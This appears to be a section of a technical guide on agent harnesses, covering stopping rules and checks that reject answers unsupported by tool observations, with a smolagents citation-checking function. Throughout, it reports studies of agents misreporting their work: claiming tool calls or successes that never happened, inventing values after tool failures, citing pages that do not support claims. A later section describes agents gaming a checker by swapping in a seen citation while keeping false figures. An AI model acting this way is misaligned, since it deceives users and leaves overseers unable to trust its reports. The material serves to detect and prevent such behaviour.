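### Stopping too early and too late

A harness that ends the run at the first message without a tool call will sometimes stop too early, while one that waits for `submit()` will sometimes continue after the work is done. None of the experiments described here compares these two stopping signals with the same model and tasks, so the argument for a final-answer tool is based on reasoning and developers' experience. Experiments from 2026 do give some idea of the consequences of each kind of mistake.

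When Lin and colleagues tested GPT-5 on difficult web searches, the one-call agent gave a third fewer correct answers with a limit of ten turns, which is already above the original limit of seven, than with a limit of 100. The gains shrank as the limit rose: going from 10 to 25 added about one percentage point of accuracy for each extra turn the agent took on average, and going from 25 to 100 added less than half a point per extra turn. These rates are rough because the tests used only 100 questions.

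The best evidence that agents stop late comes from Chen and colleagues' work with Qwen3-8B. The untrained agent took about ten extra steps on many tasks but solved no more of them than the trained agent.

A developer can choose a limit by running the agent on sample tasks, allowing far more turns than it should need, and recording the turn on which each correct run finished. The developer can then set the limit just above the point where correct answers become rare. That point came before the seventh turn for PaLM on HotpotQA, but after the 25th for GPT-5 on BrowseComp. A limit copied from an older agent may therefore be much too low for a newer one on harder tasks.

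## How can the loop reject an answer that its observations do not support?

When the model calls the final-answer tool, the harness can check the answer before ending the run. If the answer fails, the harness rejects it and gives the agent another turn. A program can easily check whether a tool ran or whether a cited page appears in the record. Deciding whether the page supports the sentence that cites it takes judgment, and automatic checkers sometimes accept unsupported sentences or reject supported ones.

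### Four kinds of unsupported answer

| What the agent does | Example | What the harness can compare |
|---|---|---|
| Answers without calling any tool | It gives the elevation of the High Plains from memory | The number of calls that ran |
| Claims a call it never made | It says that it ran the tests, but no test command ran | The claim and the log of calls |
| Goes beyond its observations | A page gives one town's rainfall, and the answer calls it the driest town in the country | The claim and the text of the observations |
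| Reports success after a tool failed | The refund tool returns an empty result, and the answer says that the refund went through | The claim and the tool's result, or the customer's account |

Developers often complain about false reports of this sort from coding agents. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) cites an analysis by Tang and colleagues of problems that developers raised in conversations with such agents. Among these problems, agents claimed actions they never performed or success they never achieved, and overstated coverage. The analysis included a false report only when a developer objected to it, so it missed any that nobody noticed.

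An unsupported answer can be true. In the board-game question from the 2022 ReAct paper, the agent had read about neither game and still gave the answer in the answer key. An answer can also be supported by the observations and still be false, because the source is wrong or the agent looked up the wrong thing.

In *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, Gurram (2026) deliberately caused wrong lookups by having the harness replace one argument of the first tool call with a wrong but valid one, such as Manchester instead of London. Across 1,085 pairs of runs with seven models, this raised the error rate from 52.4% to 74.5%. In more than half of the runs that went from right to wrong, the agent never repeated the call with the correct argument. If the tool returns 14 degrees for Manchester and the agent reports 14 degrees for London, the number matches the observation, but the observation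 is for the wrong city. Gurram suggests that a harness should also compare the arguments it executed with the user's request.

Support is still a useful sign of truth. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) rated the factuality of claims in ChatGPT's answers. Claims supported by their attached citation scored 3.47, claims supported only by search results that the answer didn't cite scored 3.33, and claims supported by neither scored lower. Some of this gap may arise because true claims are easier to find sources for.

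### How often agents give them

Gurram also gave 13 models simulated calendar, weather and medical tools and counted how often each model reported a tool's result without running any tool. The rate ranged from zero for GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-7B to 42.5% for Hermes-3-Llama-3.1-8B. These are low estimates, since the counting rule missed about a third of the cases that a judge model found.

Much of the problem came from the harness, which set no stop sequence and whose parser checked for a line starting "Final Answer:" before it checked for an action. The proprietary models produced 469 runs without a tool call, and in 462 of them the model had written an action and a final answer together. The harness accepted the answer and never ran the action. Qwen2.5-14B made tool calls in 61% of runs in this harness and in 93.5% with structured function calls. The models are old now, but the same parser would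 skip the action of any model that writes both lines at once.

Better harnesses don't remove the problem entirely. *LiveMCPBench* (2025) examined 814 tool calls by Claude Sonnet 4 and found hallucination in 9% of them. In these cases, the model usually made up intermediate information in a task with many steps.

Agents also invent values when a tool runs but returns nothing usable. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) asked Gemini 2.5 Flash for values that only a tool could supply, such as the balance of a fictional bank account, and made every tool call fail. They classed an answer as dishonest if it stated a value that the result couldn't support or gave a false reason for refusing. With a typical instruction to base answers on the tool's output, 14.1% of answers to 688 questions were dishonest.

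The rate of dishonest answers depended largely on whether the tool reported the failure. When it returned an error or a timeout, no answers were dishonest. When it reported success but returned "[REDACTED]" instead of the value, 45.3% of answers were dishonest. The rate was 23.3% for corrupted text such as "#Zx!!" and 3.5% for a response that broke off before the value.

*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) found a similar difference. Agents treated an explicit error as a problem in 91.3% of trials, but a plausible wrong value in only 58.8%. Sethi and colleagues propose that the harness replace quiet failures with explicit errors before the model reads them, for example whenever a value is empty or redacted. They have not tested this, but it seems an easy improvement. It would not catch a plausible wrong value, because nothing in the result looks like a failure.

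For deep-research agents, which search the web and write long reports, researchers usually measure whether the cited pages support the claims. *Understanding DeepResearch via Reports* (2025) describes one method, in which a program extracts each claim with its cited source and scores how well the source supports it. If a claim has several sources, each gets its own score. The results are an average score and the share of claim-source pairs with full support.

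*DeepTRACE* (2025) found that 12.5% of statements from GPT-5's deep-research mode were unsupported, compared with 23% to 47% for the search engines You.com and Perplexity. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) quotes figures from two other benchmarks. On DRBench, citation accuracy ranged from 78% for OpenAI Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search. On DRACO, which uses requests from Perplexity's users, the best system scored only 65% for citation quality. The benchmarks use different questions and definitions, so these numbers can't be used to rank the products. Still, unsupported citations appear to be common even in systems built to cite sources.

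### A prompt instruction and a way to abstain

The weakest rule against unsupported answers is an instruction in the prompt. The prompt in python-agents' *Source code for python_agents.agents* includes "Don't make up information" and an instruction to always use the tools, but it doesn't cover what to do if the tools return nothing useful.

This omission is typical. Sethi and colleagues examined the prompts of nine agent frameworks and found that none specified what the model should do after a tool failure. With the standard smolagents prompt, 12.1% of answers were dishonest. The researchers then compared several instructions on the same 688 questions:

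| Instruction about the tool's output | Dishonest answers |
|---|---|
| Base the answer on it | 14.1% |
| None | 10.2% |
| Base the answer on it, and verify it | 6.5% |
| Verify it | 4.5% |
| Base the answer on it, but first write `retrieval_status: OK` or `retrieval_status: FAILED` | 0.9% |

Sethi and colleagues say the status line worked because it gave the model something to write when it had no value to report. Compared with the original prompt, 92 answers improved and one got worse. Adding the same text to the smolagents prompt helped less, cutting the rate from 12.1% to 5.8%.

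The harness can read the status line with a simple text search. Over 99% of the answers marked `FAILED` were honest reports, while nearly half of the answers without a status line contained a fabrication. A harness could therefore refuse any answer that lacks the line.

Every tool call in the benchmark failed, so a model that always wrote `FAILED` would have had a perfect score. The experiment therefore can't show how often the status line makes a model give up on a good result. *Failure-Transparent Agents* (Zhu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) has the same limitation. All 100 of its tasks were blocked by a fixed tool failure, and some also included pressure from the user. Agents made far fewer false reports under a policy that tied claims to evidence, and their responses mostly remained useful.

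In a loop with a final-answer tool, the tool's schema is the natural place to let the agent abstain, for example with a `status` field that accepts either `found` or `not_found`. Without such an option, a strict schema can cause fabrication. If the schema for the elevation question requires two integers, `low_ft` and `high_ft`, an agent that has found no figures can pass validation only by making some up.

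An agent may also choose `not_found` too early, so the harness can require a few different searches before accepting it.

### Requiring evidence before the answer

A stronger rule is to refuse any answer until the agent has made a minimum number of evidence-gathering calls. Requiring one successful call is enough to catch an answer written entirely from memory. The harness should count only calls that returned something new, because otherwise an agent could meet a higher minimum by repeating the same search.

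*Fidelity Is Not Enough* (2026) tested rules of this kind on agents that extract values from technical datasheets. The researchers planted failures by withholding either the tools for navigating a document or the tools for cross-checking a value. They set the final value to match a reference, so a check of the value alone would pass. Rules based on which tools each run had used caught all the planted failures, including 32 with GPT-5.1 and 21 with Qwen3.6-27B. This was an easy test, because such rules are designed to detect missing tools.

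The rules fail when an agent uses the right tools on the wrong document. In a test with a decoy datasheet, Claude accurately copied a row about a motor driver but used it as evidence for a different component's operating temperature.

Setting a high minimum number of searches is probably a mistake. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) evaluated the citations of 14 models in deep-research reports. Their links usually worked and led to relevant pages, but factual accuracy was the weakest of the three measures, and it fell further as the agents searched more. A high minimum could therefore add pages to the context without improving the answer.

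### Checking citations in smolagents

In smolagents, a developer can supply a list of functions called `final_answer_checks`. In Hugging Face's 2025 code, the harness uses them like this:

1. The model submits an answer.
2. The harness passes the answer, along with its memory of the earlier turns, to each function.
3. If every function returns `True`, the run ends.
4. If a function returns `False` or raises an exception, the harness records an error, as it does for a faulty tool call, and the loop continues.

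Raising an exception is better than returning `False`, because the model then receives the exception's message instead of only the name of the function that failed.

The function below requires every cited address to appear in an observation. It assumes that the answer has three fields, `status`, `text` and `sources`, and that the search tool prints each page's address with spaces around it.

```python
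def sources_were_seen(answer, memory, agent=None):
    if answer["status"] == "not_found":
        return True
    seen = set()
    for step in memory.steps:
        if getattr(step, "error", None) is None:
            text = getattr(step, "observations", None) or ""
            seen.update(text.split())
    if not answer["sources"]:
        raise ValueError("Cite at least one page you have read.")
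    missing = [s for s in answer["sources"] if s not in seen]
    if missing:
        raise ValueError(f"In no observation: {missing}")
    return True
```

The check takes a third parameter because, according to Hugging Face's documentation, version 1.26.0 also passes the agent to each function. The check reads the `observations` and `error` fields that smolagents keeps for each turn. It ignores turns that ended in an error because the final-answer tool returns its own argument, so the harness may store a refused answer as an observation. Without this exclusion, an invented address could count as seen when the agent submitted it a second time.

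Suppose the agent has made one search, and the observation is "Source: /wiki/High_Plains The land rises from around 1,800 to 7,000 feet." The check treats three possible answers as follows:

| Text | Cited source | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1,800 to 7,000 ft | `/wiki/High_Plains` | Accepted |
| 2,000 to 5,000 ft | `/wiki/Colorado_heights` | Refused: "In no observation: ['/wiki/Colorado_heights']" |
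| 2,000 to 5,000 ft | `/wiki/High_Plains` | Accepted, although the page gives different figures |

The false claim in the bottom row passes because the function never compares the text with the page. *Improving a deep research crew*, a lesson on the agent framework CrewAI, uses an even weaker check. It looks for a summary, insights and references in a report, and sends the report back with a reason if any is missing. This checks only the report's layout, so a report full of invented references would pass.

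*OpenBioRQ* (2026) shows how much a check can miss if it only confirms that cited sources exist. Models answered biomedical research questions with citations, and a second model judged whether each real paper supported the claim that cited it.

| Model | Citations to real papers | Supports the claim | Partly supports it | Wrong paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 97 | 4.1% | 39.2% | 56.7% |
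| Qwen3.6 | 1,210 | 29.8% | 49.9% | 20.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 3,342 | 41.2% | 45.8% | 13.1% |
| All three | 4,649 | 37.4% | 46.7% | 15.9% |

All 4,649 citations would pass an existence check, but just over a third fully supported their claims. Requiring the cited address to appear in an observation is somewhat stricter, because the agent must at least have come across the page during the run.

The 2025 smolagents code skips the checks at the step limit, so a false claim that was rejected on every turn could still appear in the forced answer. The documentation for version 1.26.0 doesn't specify whether this still happens. A developer can test it with a check that always returns `False` and a limit of one turn. If the run still returns an answer, the developer should run the checks again on whatever the agent returns.

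Saving an agent to share it also leaves out the checks in that code, and only a log message warns the developer. An agent started with `python -O` also runs none of the checks, because the harness calls them inside an `assert` statement, which Python removes in optimized mode.

### Comparing each claim with the trajectory

To catch the false elevation in the table, the harness has to compare the answer's content with the observations. A simple check would reject any answer containing a number that appears in no observation. This would catch "2,000 to 5,000 ft", but it would also reject a correct conversion to metres and accept an answer that wrongly put the 7,000-foot end in the east.

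Gurram tested this rule on 600 tasks with GPT-4o-mini. The rule withheld 62 answers, but the model had got only 24% of those tasks wrong in a control run without the rule. Since the model got 56% of all tasks wrong, withholding answers at random would have caught more errors. The rule did poorly partly because the program treated list numbers and parts of dates as claims.

Another of Gurram's rules withheld the answer after a second tool error or invalid call. When Gurram rescored the runs with a more careful program, the two rules together had withheld answers on 186 tasks. The control run had got 100 of these wrong, whereas picking 186 tasks at random would have caught about 130 wrong answers. The original figures came from a crude scoring method that matched words against a reference. By that method, the second rule had looked much better than the first, because the control run had got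 85% of the tasks it withheld wrong.

The program Gurram used for rescoring is a better model for a checker. It works out which calls the task requires, verifies that the agent made them with the right arguments, and looks for specific kinds of value in the answer, such as temperatures and dates. It accepts averages, unit conversions and small rounding differences. Its results differed from those of human annotators on 18 of 85 runs. Replaying the tools supported the program in 16 of those cases, and the other two were ambiguous. The annotators had seen only descriptions of the tasks, which explains why they did worse.

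This approach requires tools that return reproducible results, and someone has to write code for each type of request. Gurram wrote parsers for 38 question templates. Writing such code is realistic for a booking service, but an agent that answers arbitrary questions would need a more flexible checker.

A second model can check the answer against the observations. The harness splits the answer into claims, gives the model each claim with the relevant observations, and asks whether the observations support it. The model should see the tool outputs but not the agent's thoughts, because the thoughts may contain the same made-up claims it is checking for.

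Models used as judges vary a lot in how well they catch unsupported answers. In *LiveMCPBench*, DeepSeek-V3 judged whether agents had completed their tasks and caught 8 of 11 errors that came from hallucinated tool use. GLM judged that 15.9% of the citations in *OpenBioRQ* had the wrong paper, while Claude Opus judged that 10.6% did. According to Sethi and colleagues, a 2026 study by Advani found that no model tested as a judge scored above 0.65 at detecting false claims of success, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

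The judge also needs to see the trajectory. In Gurram's study, three models judged answers against descriptions of the tasks and marked 29.4% of Gemini 2.0 Flash's answers as correct. The program that read the trajectories accepted only 5.6%, because the agent had called no tool in 94% of its runs. Without the trajectory, a judge could accept a fluent answer about the right city even if no weather tool had run.

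### Testing the outcome itself

If the task was to change something, the harness can ignore the agent's report and inspect the result. Agentic Software Engineering, an online guide, describes a way to do this in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. A script called a stop hook runs the tests and prevents the agent from finishing until they pass.

An outcome test can accept good work that the model failed to report as successful, as well as catch false claims. Guo and colleagues used a similar test in their genetics agent. After each step, the harness checked whether the expected files existed, contained data and had the right structure. In 16 runs it overruled the model 15 times, always because the work was valid but the model hadn't reported success. The model had wrongly reported failure in nine of those cases and had used up its tool calls in the other six.

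The verifier can test only what the developer thought to include, though. When the researchers deliberately damaged files, it was right in 21 of 35 cases. In a wider test with artificial faults, it caught 39 of 87. Comparing files with stored correct results caught all 12 that had the right structure but wrong numbers. Such results exist only for work that someone has already done correctly, so they are more useful for testing an agent than for checking its work on new data.

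A question about the High Plains has no such outcome to inspect. For research tasks, comparing claims with sources is the strongest rule available.

### Can strict checks make answers worse?

Strict checks can lead a model to satisfy the checker without correcting its answer. Rejecting an answer during a run doesn't change the model's parameters, but it does add the reason for the rejection to the context. After reading that `/wiki/Colorado_heights` is in no observation, the agent can keep its false figures and cite `/wiki/High_Plains` instead. This is the bottom row of the earlier table, and it is worse than the original answer because the citation now looks sound.

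The wording of the refusal can make the agent less likely to pass the check without fixing its answer. "Find a page that gives these figures, remove them, or answer `not_found`" is better than a message that only says the address is wrong. A developer can also compare a sample of accepted answers with their sources by hand. If the agent has learned to pass the check without fixing its answers, the share of false answers in the sample will stay high even as refusals become rare.

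The danger is greater in training, because training makes a trick that passes the check more likely in future runs. Sethi and colleagues suggest using the status line as a training target but have not trained a model on it. Training only on broken tools would reward a model for always writing `FAILED`, so the data would need working tools as well. Better reasoning is no substitute for such training, since *The Reasoning Trap* (2025) reports that improving a model's reasoning increases tool hallucination. In its tests, a model gets a request for information, such as the current time in a particular town, but has either no tools or only an irrelevant one.

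The other objection is that checks waste turns on answers that were already right. The amount of waste depends partly on how many answers are unsupported. Suppose 10 of every 100 answers are unsupported, and a checker rejects eight of them but also rejects one in ten of the supported answers. It rejects 17 answers in total, nine of which were supported. The share of rejections that are mistaken grows as unsupported answers become rarer.

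A needless refusal can also damage a good answer. *Beyond Single-shot Writing* (2026) asked deep-research agents to revise their reports, and OpenAI's agent lost an average of seven supported claims and 11 citations. Another agent, when asked to reflect on its draft, added claims faster than it added support for them. These requests were general, so a refusal that names one faulty claim may do less harm. It would still be sensible to ask the agent to change only that claim.

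Given these objections, the harness should match its response to the reliability of the check. If no tool has run, or a cited address is missing from the record, the harness can refuse the answer with little risk. If a second model merely doubts a claim, one refusal is enough. If the agent submits the claim again, the harness can return the answer with the doubtful claim marked and let the person who asked decide.
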